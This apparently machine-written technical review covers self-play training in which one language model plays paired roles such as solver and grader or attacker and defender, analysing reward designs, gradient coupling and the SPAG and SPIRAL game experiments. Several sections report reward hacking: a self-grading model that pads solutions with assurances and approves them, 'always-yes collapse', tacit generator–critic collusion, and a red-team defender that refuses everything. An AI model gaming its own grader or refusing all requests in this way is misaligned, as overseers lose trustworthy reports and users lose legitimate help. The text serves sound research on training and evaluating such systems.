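# Adversarial and cooperative rewards between roles played by one model

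## One model in two roles, and why their rewards matter

A large language model can play more than one role in its own training. It can write solutions and grade them, attack a chatbot and defend it, or set problems and solve them. Its output in one role becomes training material for the other, so the process needs few or no human labels. The idea comes from self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players of chess and Go this way. More recently, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red through attacker–defender self-play and used it to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks, as La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and Fragments*.

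Designers of such a loop must decide how to reward each role. If both roles are rewarded for the same outcome, they can adapt to each other without getting better at the task. Many designers therefore make the rewards adversarial, so that one role gains what the other loses.

### A model that grades its own work

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to solve grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, using the model's own grading as the reward. After the model wrote a solution, the same weights received the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was higher the more probable they made the reply "Yes". Although the reward did not use the correct answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to a run that did use them. But when the researchers kept training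 long past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with stock assurances that the answer must be right, and the model graded them as correct.

In accommodation, two roles adjust to each other so that their rewards look good while the task is not done better. Suppose the solver gets six problems out of ten right and the grader passes exactly those six, so the solver's average reward is 0.6. Training can raise that average to 1.0 by teaching the solver the other four problems or by teaching the grader to pass everything. In the second case, accuracy stays at 60%, but the solver still gets full reward, and so does the grader if it shares the solver's reward.

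Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) recorded a severe case in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions and used the same weights to grade each response against a checklist of requirements. They trained both roles together on the grader's own verdicts. Within 400 steps, the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a simple program can check (such as a length limit or a forbidden word), fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the measured reward improved. They call this "always-yes collapse".

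### How one network plays two roles

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. Write π(y | x; θ) for the probability that it produces text y after input x, where θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, this rule for choosing an output is a policy. To get two roles out of one policy, the designer changes x. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, insert the state s of a word game into two different templates:

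attacker(u | s) = π(u | attack prompt containing s; θ)

defender(v | s) = π(v | defence prompt containing s; θ)

The template is a role prompt, an instruction that sets which role the network plays. The same θ appears on both lines because the two roles share weights.

A reward is a number that the training loop attaches to an output. Whether 0.7 is a good reward depends on what the model usually earns, so training works with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average. Suppose the model writes four solutions to one problem, and three earn 1 while the last earns 0. The average is 0.75. Each correct solution has an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one has −0.75. A policy-gradient update then moves the weights:

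change in θ = step size × advantage × ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

The final factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make text y more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the update, because the baseline shifts by the same amount. If every output earns the same reward, as when a grader approves everything, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing.

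When one model plays two roles, each role usually needs its own baseline. If the attacker wins most games merely because it moves first, a baseline averaged over both roles would treat that advantage as skill. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract each role's average return from that role's returns.

Putting both roles in one network saves the memory a separate adversary would need. It also avoids training two adversarial networks, which *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes as notoriously unstable. Practice in one role may improve the other. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), one model both writes optimisation problems and solves them, on the reasoning that practice at writing valid formulations improves the solving, and practice at solving improves the writing. And because the opponent improves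 whenever the model does, the difficulty rises with the model's ability without a preset schedule.

### Cooperative, zero-sum and mixed rewards

A generator submits either a sound or a flawed solution, and a critic either approves it or objects. Each cell below gives illustrative rewards, first the generator's and then the critic's.

A cooperative reward pays both roles for the same outcome. Here the outcome is approval:

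| Cooperative | Critic approves | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Flawed solution | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two rows are identical, so nothing in the reward favours sound work. The problem is what this reward is based on, since cooperative rewards can also use a firmer basis. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which solver and verifier share one target, the probability of a known correct answer. With a target like that, the lower row drops to zero.

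Under a zero-sum reward, one role's gain is exactly the other's loss. The critic now earns 1 for exposing a real flaw, and loses 1 for missing a flaw or for objecting to sound work:

| Zero-sum | Critic approves | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Flawed solution | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

A mixed reward, which game theorists call general-sum, leaves the roles with partly common and partly conflicting interests. This one takes the zero-sum table and adds 2 for both roles whenever the solution is sound:

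| Mixed | Critic approves | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Flawed solution | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Unlike the approval table, the zero-sum and mixed tables need a way to tell whether the solution is sound. If neither role controls the ruling on soundness, it is an outside check. Game rules, a code interpreter, a known answer or a separate judge can all provide such a check.

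### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time. Each player then averages 0 and can't raise that average by switching strategy alone.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as the gap between a policy's value at equilibrium and what it earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. If a player chooses rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of rounds and loses 20%. The opponent gains 0.4 per round on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.4.

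Self-play scores can hide this weakness completely. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock tie every round and average 0, which is the equilibrium value, but an opponent who plays paper beats either of them every time. An exact best response is infeasible to compute for language models, so researchers test the policy against held-out opponents, which it never played in training.

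The three reward tables have different equilibria. Under the cooperative reward, a critic approving a flawed solution is as stable an equilibrium as a critic approving a sound one. The mixed reward has only the desirable equilibrium, in which the generator submits sound work and the critic approves it. Sound work earns the generator a higher reward whatever the critic does, and the critic then does best to approve. Under the zero-sum reward, no pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium, the generator randomly submits sound work two-thirds of the time and the critic randomly approves two-thirds of the time, so a third of solutions are still flawed. The zero-sum reward removes the incentive to collude, but these payoffs don't make sound work the generator's best policy.

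### The hope behind opposed rewards

A critic that earns reward only by exposing errors has no reason to let them pass. Every error the generator leaves in is a chance for the critic to earn, and the better the generator hides its errors, the more the critic stands to gain from learning to find them. Nor can the two rewards rise together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, rely on this when they train one model as attacker and defender. An external judge scores each exchange, and the attack reward is 1 minus the defence reward, a coupling that they say prevents "degenerate solutions where both objectives improve simultaneously". (The two rewards sum to 1 here, but the constant drops out with the baseline.)

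In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the game's value against every opponent, including those it never trained against. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies this to Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model both attacks and defends, and proves that at equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. The defender can always refuse, and a refusal scores 0, so at equilibrium the defender averages at least 0. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores −1, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

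The theorem is sound, but *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that a defender that refuses everything can also be at an equilibrium, where it is perfectly safe but useless. The theorem also describes an equilibrium that training may never reach. Self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains. With hidden information or mixed rewards, it can cycle, and the resulting policies can be easy to exploit. Self-RedTeam hides each role's private reasoning from the other, so the convergence guarantee does not cover it.

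Much of what is called self-play is not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues make this point about systems in which one model acts as proposer, solver and verifier, but they also claim that such systems have no Nash equilibrium. That claim is too strong, because every finite game has at least one. Outside zero-sum games, however, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff against unknown opponents.

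Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) are even more pessimistic. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, they claim that even pairing a generator with an adversarial or checker model tends to lead to reward hacking "via tacit cooperation". They cite earlier work for this claim but do not test it, so it remains a conjecture.

### Three questions that opposition runs together

The hope treats as one question what are really three:

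- Do the roles want different things? In other words, does the reward pay them for different outcomes?
- Can they change independently, or does an update for one role also alter the other?
- Do they know different things, so that one can recognise an error that the other makes?

Zero-sum rewards remove the incentive for a critic to approve everything, but the two roles still share weights. La Malfa and colleagues argue that opposed rewards on shared weights can still produce implicit coordination, because each role's update also changes the other. Nor can any reward make a critic report a flaw that it cannot recognise, so a blind spot shared by both roles can persist through training.

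Experiments at Cohere help separate the effect of a grader's independence from the effect of its knowledge. Dash and colleagues attribute the collapse they saw to two causes. One is "gradient coupling", in which an update to shared weights can raise the reward by making the grader more lenient as well as by improving the response. The other is "correlated priors", meaning that the grader is likely to be overconfident about the same responses that the generator produces most easily. In another experiment, they used a fixed copy of the initial model as the grader, so it could not become more lenient. Training did not collapse, but the score did not improve either, going from 73.89% to 73.83% after 200 steps. With the same checklists and a larger outside model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the grader, the score reached 84.00%.

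A model learns more from its own copy in some set-ups than in others. On school mathematics, Rentschler and Roberts found large gains with both a live grader and a frozen copy, and little difference between the two. They take this as a sign that training did little to change how well the model grades. Swapping the grader for another model also affected accuracy less than swapping the solver did, which fits the hypothesis that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

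Designers can separate the roles to four degrees:

- Role prompt: one set of weights, with only the instruction telling the roles apart.
- Adapter: one frozen network, with a small set of extra trainable weights for each role.
- Separately trained copy: two full networks that start from the same weights and then train apart.
- Different model: two networks with different origins.

Adapters add few parameters to a model. In *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026), the verifier is the generator's own frozen network plus an adapter and a small scoring component, which together equal about 1% of the network's parameters. Separate adapters stop one role's update from overwriting the other's weights, though each role still affects the other through the text it produces.

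Even using a different model as a grader may not add different knowledge. Rentschler and Roberts added three frozen models from other developers to the grading panel and averaged the verdicts. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the generator found empty forms of argument that most of the panel accepted. Showing the grader the true answer in 1% of the prompts preserved accuracy far better.

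## What opposed rewards do to a single set of weights

When one network plays both attacker and defender under opposed rewards, training adds the two roles' updates together. Some algebra shows when the combined update helps both roles and when it keeps both from performing as well as they could.

### Two gradients and one update

Let V be the defender's expected payoff. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's expected payoff is −V. Suppose first that the roles have separate networks, with weights a for the attacker and d for the defender. Each role then has its own gradient, the direction in which a small change to its weights raises its payoff fastest:

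g_D = ∂V/∂d

g_A = −∂V/∂a

The minus sign appears because the attacker gains when V falls.

A single network has only one set of weights, θ, but training still computes the two gradients separately. In *GameSmith* (2026), which trains a model through self-play on synthesised games, the model plays against a copy of itself that counts as part of the environment, so no gradient passes through the copy. Training does this for each of the two seats and sums the results. It can't simply maximise the average return of both seats, because in a zero-sum game that average is always zero. Cheng and colleagues also hold one role fixed while they compute the other's gradient. With a step size η, the update is:

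change in θ = η(g_D + g_A)

Two separate networks stop changing only when g_D = 0 and g_A = 0, so no small change to either one would increase its reward. A shared network stops when g_D + g_A = 0, which also happens when the two gradients are equal and opposite. In that case, each role could still increase its own reward, but the other role's gradient cancels the update.

### Why the training payoff hides the problem

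Under weight sharing, a change to θ affects V through the attacks as well as through the replies, so the full gradient of V is g_D − g_A. If only the defender takes a step, θ moves by η g_D, and to first order:

change in V = η g_D·(g_D − g_A) = η(|g_D|² − g_A·g_D)

With separate weights, the change would be η|g_D|². The extra term, g_A·g_D, measures the coupling between the roles. When it is negative, the defender's step also makes the attacker worse, so V rises by more than it would with separate weights. When it is positive, the step also improves the attacker, so V rises by less.

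Now let both roles step at once, as they do in practice:

change in V = η(g_D + g_A)·(g_D − g_A) = η(|g_D|² − |g_A|²)

The coupling term has disappeared. Separate networks give the same result, since the defender's step adds η|g_D|² and the attacker's step takes away η|g_A|².

The coupling remains but affects both roles equally. Against a frozen copy of the old attacker, the updated defender gains η(|g_D|² + g_A·g_D). Against a frozen copy of the old defender, the updated attacker gains η(|g_A|² + g_A·g_D). If the gradients conflict, both roles improve less than separate networks would. These equal shortfalls cancel when the updated roles play each other, so a developer who watches only the payoff during training can't see them. Testing each role against earlier checkpoints or a newly trained opponent can reveal them.

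### A worked example

Suppose that each role consists of a single number, and that the defender's payoff is:

V(a, d) = ½(a − 3)² − ½(d − 1)²

The attacker picks a to lower V, so its best choice is a = 3. The defender picks d to raise V, so its best choice is d = 1. Neither choice depends on what the other player does, so any failure must come from sharing weights. The gradients are g_A = 3 − a and g_D = 1 − d.

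Separate players reach a = 3 and d = 1, where V = 0. Tied players must use the same number, a = d = θ. Their summed gradient is 4 − 2θ, so they stop at θ = 2, where V is also 0. There, g_A = 1 and g_D = −1, so each player would still gain by moving alone. A fresh attacker trained against the frozen defender moves to 3 and lowers V to −½, while a fresh defender trained against the frozen attacker moves to 1 and raises V to +½.

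| | Attacker | Defender | V in training | V with a fresh attacker | V with a fresh defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tied | 2 | 2 | 0 | −½ | +½ |
| Shared number plus offsets | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each tied player therefore has an exploitability of ½, although the training payoff equals the equilibrium value. The path to that value doesn't reveal the exploitability either, because V follows the same curve in both runs, 4e^(−2t), if they start from zero and take very small steps. Here t is the number of steps times η.

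Sharing also helps at first. While θ is below 1, both players gain when it increases, so each benefits from the other's updates. Their interests diverge after that. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, with one role that searches for information and another that writes the answer. A shared adapter did slightly better early in training, but separate adapters then overtook it by a growing margin. Those two roles cooperate, so opposed rewards can't explain the result. Roles that need different skills can interfere with each other even when they share a goal.

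The tied players' stopping point depends on each role's weight in the sum. If the defender's gradient counts three times as much as the attacker's, they stop at θ = 1.5, closer to the defender's best choice. A fresh attacker can then lower V only to −⅛, but a fresh defender can raise it to 1⅛. Real training can create such an imbalance unintentionally. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) measures each role's share of the summed gradient and finds that averaging the loss over sequences can concentrate the gradient in one role. In the case it examines, that role aggregates other roles' answers. Its share was about as large when the roles had separate policies, so sharing a policy determined only which weights the gradient changed.

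Giving each role its own offset avoids this problem, as the bottom row of the table shows. Let a = θ + α and d = θ + δ, where θ is shared and α and δ are the offsets. Training changes α in proportion to g_A alone and δ in proportion to g_D alone, so it stops only when both gradients are zero. The players again reach 3 and 1, for example with θ = 2, α = 1 and δ = −1. Most of the parameters can be shared, provided that each role also has some of its own.

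### When the gradients agree and when they cancel

The cosine between the two gradients, g_A·g_D divided by the product of their lengths, measures their alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A shared network can stop too early only if the cosine is exactly −1 and the gradients have the same length, but it can slow down well before that.

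In a symmetric game the cosine is 1. Both players of rock-paper-scissors have the same moves, and swapping them only flips the sign of the payoff. When a policy plays itself, any change that helps it as one player helps it equally as the other, so g_D = g_A, and their sum is zero only if both are zero. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) proves that in symmetric zero-sum games with a smoothing term added to the payoffs, a policy is in equilibrium with itself exactly when no change of policy would improve it to first order. This guarantee doesn't extend to attackers and defenders, because they have different jobs.

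Different roles can require the same skill. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) studies a game in which the attacker divides pieces into two sets and the defender destroys one. Playing either role well means judging which set is more dangerous, so the researchers could train one network to make that judgement and use it for both players.

At the other extreme, opposed rewards cancel completely. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that writes strategies for both players of a game in a single answer. If training gives the answer a reward of r in the first player's role and −r in the second's, and pools all these rewards into one group, the group's average is zero. The two advantages are then r/σ and −r/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation.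 Both multiply the gradient of the same text, so the two updates cancel for every answer. The paper avoids this by rewarding the model for proposing a pair of strategies with low exploitability.

The proof does not apply to separate copies of the policy or to roles with separate baselines. It also does not describe a normal exchange between attacker and defender, where the attack and the reply are different texts written in response to different prompts.

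### The self-consistency argument

In *The Attacker in the Mirror* (May 2026), La Malfa and colleagues argue that real attack-and-defence training suffers from something close to the tied players' problem. They treat the attacker and the defender as one policy and split its update into two forces. When the defender resists an attack, one force makes the safe reply more likely and the other makes the attack less likely. The model therefore drifts away from prompts it already handles instead of discovering stronger attacks, which they call self-consistency. When an attack succeeds, one force reinforces it and the other suppresses the weakness that let it through. They conclude that the gradients conflict and the model settles into a "stagnant middle ground", much as the tied players settle at 2.

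The argument describes a possible failure but doesn't show that sharing weights must cause it. An attacker with its own network would also learn to drop attacks that fail, since that is how it finds better ones. When an attack succeeds, the two training updates apply to different texts. One makes the attack more likely under the attacker's prompt, and the other makes the unsafe reply less likely under the defender's. These updates conflict only if they require changing the same weights in opposite directions.

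A footnote to the argument drops the instructions to each role "without loss of generality", but these role prompts matter. In Self-RedTeam, the system under criticism, the model receives one instruction when it attacks and a different one when it defends. These instructions can have the same effect as the offsets. The wording of each prompt stays fixed, but a large network can adjust weights that have an effect mainly when that prompt is present, so the same θ can produce quite different behaviour in the two roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, the Self-RedTeam paper, also reports that normalising advantages separately for each role was critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards.

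La Malfa and colleagues' argument also has a mathematical problem. They define the defender's objective, J_D, as the expected reward when θ controls both roles, and the attacker's objective, J_A, as its negative. Since J_A = −J_D for every θ, the total gradients of the two objectives always sum to zero, and training on that sum would never change the model. But the formula they give for the sum is g_D + g_A, the sum of the per-role gradients, which is generally not zero. They also warn that a step that improves the defender could raise the attacker's objective, but under their definitions a step along the gradient of J_D must lower J_A. With per-role gradients, a defender-only step changes J_A by η(g_A·g_D − |g_D|²), so it can help the attacker, but only if g_A·g_D is larger than |g_D|².

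The paper's analysis of separate adapters does hold. With separate adapters, a defender-only step changes V by η|g_D|², with no coupling term. Separate adapters also did better than Self-RedTeam on many safety tests in the paper's experiments, but that comparison doesn't show that removing the coupling caused the difference. How strongly shared weights couple the roles is an empirical question.

### How strong the coupling is in practice

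*Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026), a later paper by La Malfa and colleagues, including two of the Self-RedTeam researchers, compared the gradients that the two roles would send to the shared weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B played both roles in 500 conversations, half of them built on harmful requests. On the harmful requests, the cosine between each conversation's two gradients averaged about −0.01, roughly three times the magnitude that chance alone would typically produce. It was negative in 66% of those conversations, compared with the 50% expected from unrelated gradients. Adding the two gradients cancelled about 0.9% of their combined squared length.

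Further checks tied the conflict to the opposed rewards:

- **Mismatched conversations:** pairing the attacker's gradient from one conversation with the defender's from another gave a cosine of about +0.001.
- **No rewards:** when each role simply made its own text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059.
- **Final verdict only:** the training run divided the reward among the turns of the conversation, and without that division the conflict was about six times as strong, at −0.057.
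- **Separate adapters:** the researchers found no conflict that they could distinguish from chance.

The gradients do conflict, but a cosine of −0.01 is far from the −1 at which learning would stop. The measurement may understate the conflict, because the gradient from a single conversation is very noisy and noise pulls a cosine towards zero. Gradients averaged over many conversations could conflict more. The researchers also took these shared-weight gradients from the base model, before any self-play. In the worked example the two players agree at that stage and conflict only later, so the starting cosine is weak evidence of where a long run on shared weights would end.

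*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect weak coupling in general. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, coding and logic, then compared the weight changes for different subjects. The cosine similarities were around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning and about 0.1 or higher with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. They attribute part of the difference to the advantages, which sum to zero within a group of attempts at one prompt. The component shared by all the attempts' gradients therefore cancels, leaving only what separates good attempts from bad ones. This fits the finding that removing the rewards made the attacker's and defender's gradients more alike.

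None of those subjects had opposed rewards, so the result shows only that conflict between roles need not be large. A tiny cosine also doesn't mean that training on one subject leaves another unaffected. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the same model's science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. To find out whether sharing weights makes a model worse at a role, researchers also have to test the model's behaviour in that role.

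### Why separate weights leave shared blind spots

If each role has its own adapter or its own copy of the network, the coupling is gone altogether and the roles can change independently, but they still start with the same blind spots.

In principle the critic could learn to overcome them, since the reward pays it for catching errors. Whether it does depends on how often it already succeeds. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and their average reward is the baseline. Say that a critic examines one flawed solution k times and catches the error with probability p each time. The chance that every attempt catches it is pᵏ, and the chance that every attempt misses it is (1 − p)ᵏ. The group has mixed outcomes with probability:

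1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

A uniform group teaches the critic nothing, because every advantage is zero.

| Chance of catching the error (p) | Mixed groups, k = 4 | Mixed groups, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With four attempts per group, the critic can learn from seven groups in eight if it catches an error half the time, but from only about one in thirteen if it catches the error one time in fifty. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) uses the same formula to show that, with eight attempts, at least half of groups are mixed when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. The signal fades quickly outside that range. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that about two-thirds of groups of eight provide no signal at p = 0.05.

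A rare success does have a strong effect when it occurs. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of the update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. For four attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5 when two succeed and 0.43 when only one does. But few groups contain a success when p is low, so the average of this factor over all groups of four is about twelve times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.02.

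*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. That may suit a model learning to solve problems, since it can leave the hardest ones until later. But it is a serious weakness for a critic, which learns least from the errors it most needs to learn about.

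In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on the GSM8K word problems with four attempts per problem. In one run, 69% of groups were uniform: in 55% every attempt was wrong, and in 14.5% every attempt was right. If the model had solved every problem at its average rate of about 25%, only 32% of groups would have been uniform. The share was higher because the model nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others. In a separate measurement with two attempts per group, the estimated success rate was zero on 57.5% of the problems, although the true rate on some of them was probably low rather than zero.

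The same experiments tested two remedies. With four attempts per problem, final accuracy was 28.4%, barely above the untrained model's 25.5%. Doubling the attempts raised it to 81.7%. The other remedy kept four attempts but replaced the group average with a fixed baseline, so that a correct answer always counted +1 and a wrong one −1. This raised accuracy to 73.8%. With the fixed baseline, the model can learn even from four wrong answers, because making those answers less likely leaves more probability for a correct one.

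Both remedies need p to be above zero. More attempts help only if one of them eventually succeeds, and at p = 0.02 a critic needs about 35 attempts for an even chance of a mixed group. A fixed baseline fails at p = 0 because every possible output earns −1. The updates against those outputs cancel on average, so training has no consistent direction.

Opposed rewards can show the critic a rare kind of error more often. Suppose an outside check identifies the flawed solutions, and the generator earns a reward for each flaw the critic misses. The critic catches some of the generator's errors and misses others, so the generator learns to produce more of the kind that gets through, and the critic sees more of that kind. If the critic catches 2% of them, it can learn from about eight of every hundred additional groups of four. If it catches none, it learns nothing from additional groups, while the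 generator gets better at producing errors the critic misses.

The generator may also fail to detect the error. If it makes the same mistake in every attempt and the critic approves every time, the generator's rewards are uniform too, so neither role has an advantage to learn from. Separating the weights changes nothing at the start of training, because the formula depends only on p and k. A known answer doesn't help either if it only gives every missed error the same low reward. The critic needs information that makes at least some of its attempts succeed, such as the known answers that Rentschler and Roberts put in some of the grader's prompts.

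## Word games and table games played by one model against itself

In games with fixed rules, a program outside the model can determine who won. The winner earns a reward of 1 and the loser earns −1. Two projects have trained language models on such games, with a single set of weights playing both sides. SPAG, from 2024, uses a word-guessing game. SPIRAL, from 2025, uses tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a trading game. Both aimed to improve the model's general reasoning, so they measured success mainly by scores on reasoning tests.

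### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng and colleagues built SPAG (Self-Playing Adversarial language Game) around a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a target word that the defender can't see, and the two hold a conversation. The attacker loses by saying the word, and wins if the defender says it without realising it is the target. The defender may announce one guess, winning if it is right and losing if it is wrong. If neither has won after five turns, the game is a draw.

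In one game the target word was "momentum". The attacker asked what property keeps a moving ball going in the same direction, and the defender lost by answering that it was the ball's momentum. A good attacker has to get the defender to say the word without making it so obvious that the defender guesses it is the target.

Both role prompts contain the full rules and the conversation so far. They differ only at the end, where each names the role. The attacker's prompt also gives the target word, and the defender's asks for a response that helps to infer it. GPT-4 rewrote these prompts in eight ways so that the model would not depend on one wording.

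A program decides the winner by matching words, so neither player can dispute the result. It lists the target's plural and tense forms, then searches for them in what each player wrote. If the defender uses one of these forms outside a formal guess, the attacker wins, whatever the defender had in mind. This is a crude test. In a game with the target "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination" in its first reply and still won, presumably because that form was not on the list.

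### Training on the winner's moves

The main model, LLaMA-2-7B, could not reliably follow the rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained it to imitate GPT-4. GPT-4 played against itself once for each of 30,000 common words, and the smaller model learned to reproduce the winner's turns. Self-play then ran for three rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model.
2. Have the copy play both roles, with one game for each word on a list of about 50,000.
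3. Keep the attacker's turns from games that the attacker won and the defender's turns from games that the defender won.
4. Train the model on those turns, with a penalty for moving too far from the frozen copy. Mix in ordinary instruction-following examples from a dataset called Alpaca to preserve its general abilities.

Cheng and colleagues spread the winner's reward over its turns, with more for the later ones. They assumed that a model playing against a copy of itself has an expected reward of zero at every point in the game, so they used a baseline of zero for both roles.

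The loser's turns were dropped from training because negative advantages made it unstable and damaged the model's general language ability. One likely reason is that training can lower a text's log-probability without limit but can raise it only to zero, where the text is certain. Without the loser's turns, training never directly penalised a losing move.

The training signal still resembles a zero-sum reward. Rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss differ from rewards of 1 and −1 only by a scale factor and a constant, and the constant drops out of the average update. If no games were drawn and all were equally long, training on the winners' moves alone would therefore start with an average update in the same direction as zero-sum training on both players' moves, but half as large. Losing moves become less likely because raising the probability of winning moves lowers theirs. The similarity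 weakens during a round because the model keeps changing while its training games stay the same.

### What the comparison with guessing games shows

Cheng and colleagues took the geometric mean of the model's scores on eight tests. The original LLaMA-2-7B scored 49.17. Imitation followed by ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the score to 51.20, and three rounds of SPAG raised it to 52.58. For comparison, they trained models on two non-adversarial games, 20 Questions and Guess My City, in which one player thinks of an object or a city and the other asks questions to identify it. After self-play, these models scored 47.79 and 48.78, both lower than the original.

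Cheng and colleagues take the better results from Taboo as evidence for adversarial games. But the models trained on guessing games had only one round of self-play, so the fairest comparison is with SPAG after its first round:

| Game | After imitation | After one round of self-play | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Taboo | 50.22 | 51.69 | +1.47 |
| 20 Questions | 46.43 | 47.79 | +1.36 |
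| Guess My City | 49.46 | 48.78 | −0.68 |

Self-play helped almost as much in 20 Questions as in Taboo. The 20 Questions model finished lower than the Taboo model because imitation training had already damaged it, cutting its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 45.80 to 36.93. Some of its gain from self-play may be recovery.

The Alpaca examples also account for part of the Taboo gain. Ordinary fine-tuning without any self-play raised the imitation model's score by 0.98, and the first round of SPAG scored only 0.49 higher than this fine-tuned control.

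The games differ in more than their rewards. The guessing-game models trained on 10,000 self-play games each, while SPAG drew on a list of 50,000 words. Guess My City covers only cities, and Cheng and colleagues concede that this narrow range is probably why self-play on it did not help. To isolate the effect of opposition, researchers would have to change only the reward within a single game, as others have done with the negotiation game Deal or No Deal.

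The trained model's only outside opponent was GPT-4, which it played twice for each of 168 test words, once in each role. The model's average win rate rose after every round of self-play. This is better evidence than its results against itself, but the model was already familiar with GPT-4's play because it had learned the game by imitating it. The win rate also excludes games in which a player broke the rules. Cheng and colleagues caution that they have not studied whether the model learned to bluff or cheat to win.

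### Three table games and one shared policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on three games:

- **Tic-tac-toe:** both players can see the whole board.
- **Kuhn poker:** the deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card and the third stays hidden. Players can check, bet, call or fold, so they have to decide when to bluff.
- **Simple negotiation:** the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold, which each of them values differently. A trade can benefit both, but the reward records only a win, a loss or a draw.

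One policy plays both sides, and its prompt gives the role and the state of the game. At each turn the model writes its reasoning and then a move, and receives a reward only when the game ends. SPIRAL trains on both won and lost games. It updates the model after every batch of 128 samples, so the opponent is always nearly up to date.

### A separate baseline for each role

SPAG assumed that neither role had an advantage. SPIRAL instead estimates each role's expected result, using a method that Liu and colleagues call role-conditioned advantage estimation:

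1. When a game ends, record the first player's return, R, as 1, 0 or −1. The second player's return is −R.
2. For each role in each game, keep a running average of its returns, b. After every game, replace b with 0.95b plus 0.05 times the new return.
3. Subtract b from the return to get that role's advantage.
4. Apply that advantage to everything that the role wrote during the game.

A single baseline for both roles would stay at zero, because their returns cancel. By the end of SPIRAL's training, the first player was winning 62.4% of self-play games and the second player 37.6%. With no draws, the first player's average return is 0.624 − 0.376 = 0.248, and the second player's is −0.248. The advantages are then:

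| | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Either role, with a shared baseline of 0 | +1 | −1 |
| First player, with its own baseline of 0.248 | +0.752 | −1.248 |
| Second player, with its own baseline of −0.248 | +1.248 | −0.752 |

With separate baselines, a win from the weaker position counts for more. With the shared baseline, 1,000 games would give the first player's texts a total advantage of +248 and the second player's −248, regardless of how well either played. This imbalance has no effect on average, because a model can't make everything it writes more probable at once. But in a small batch, it reinforces whatever the first player wrote and discourages whatever the second player wrote.

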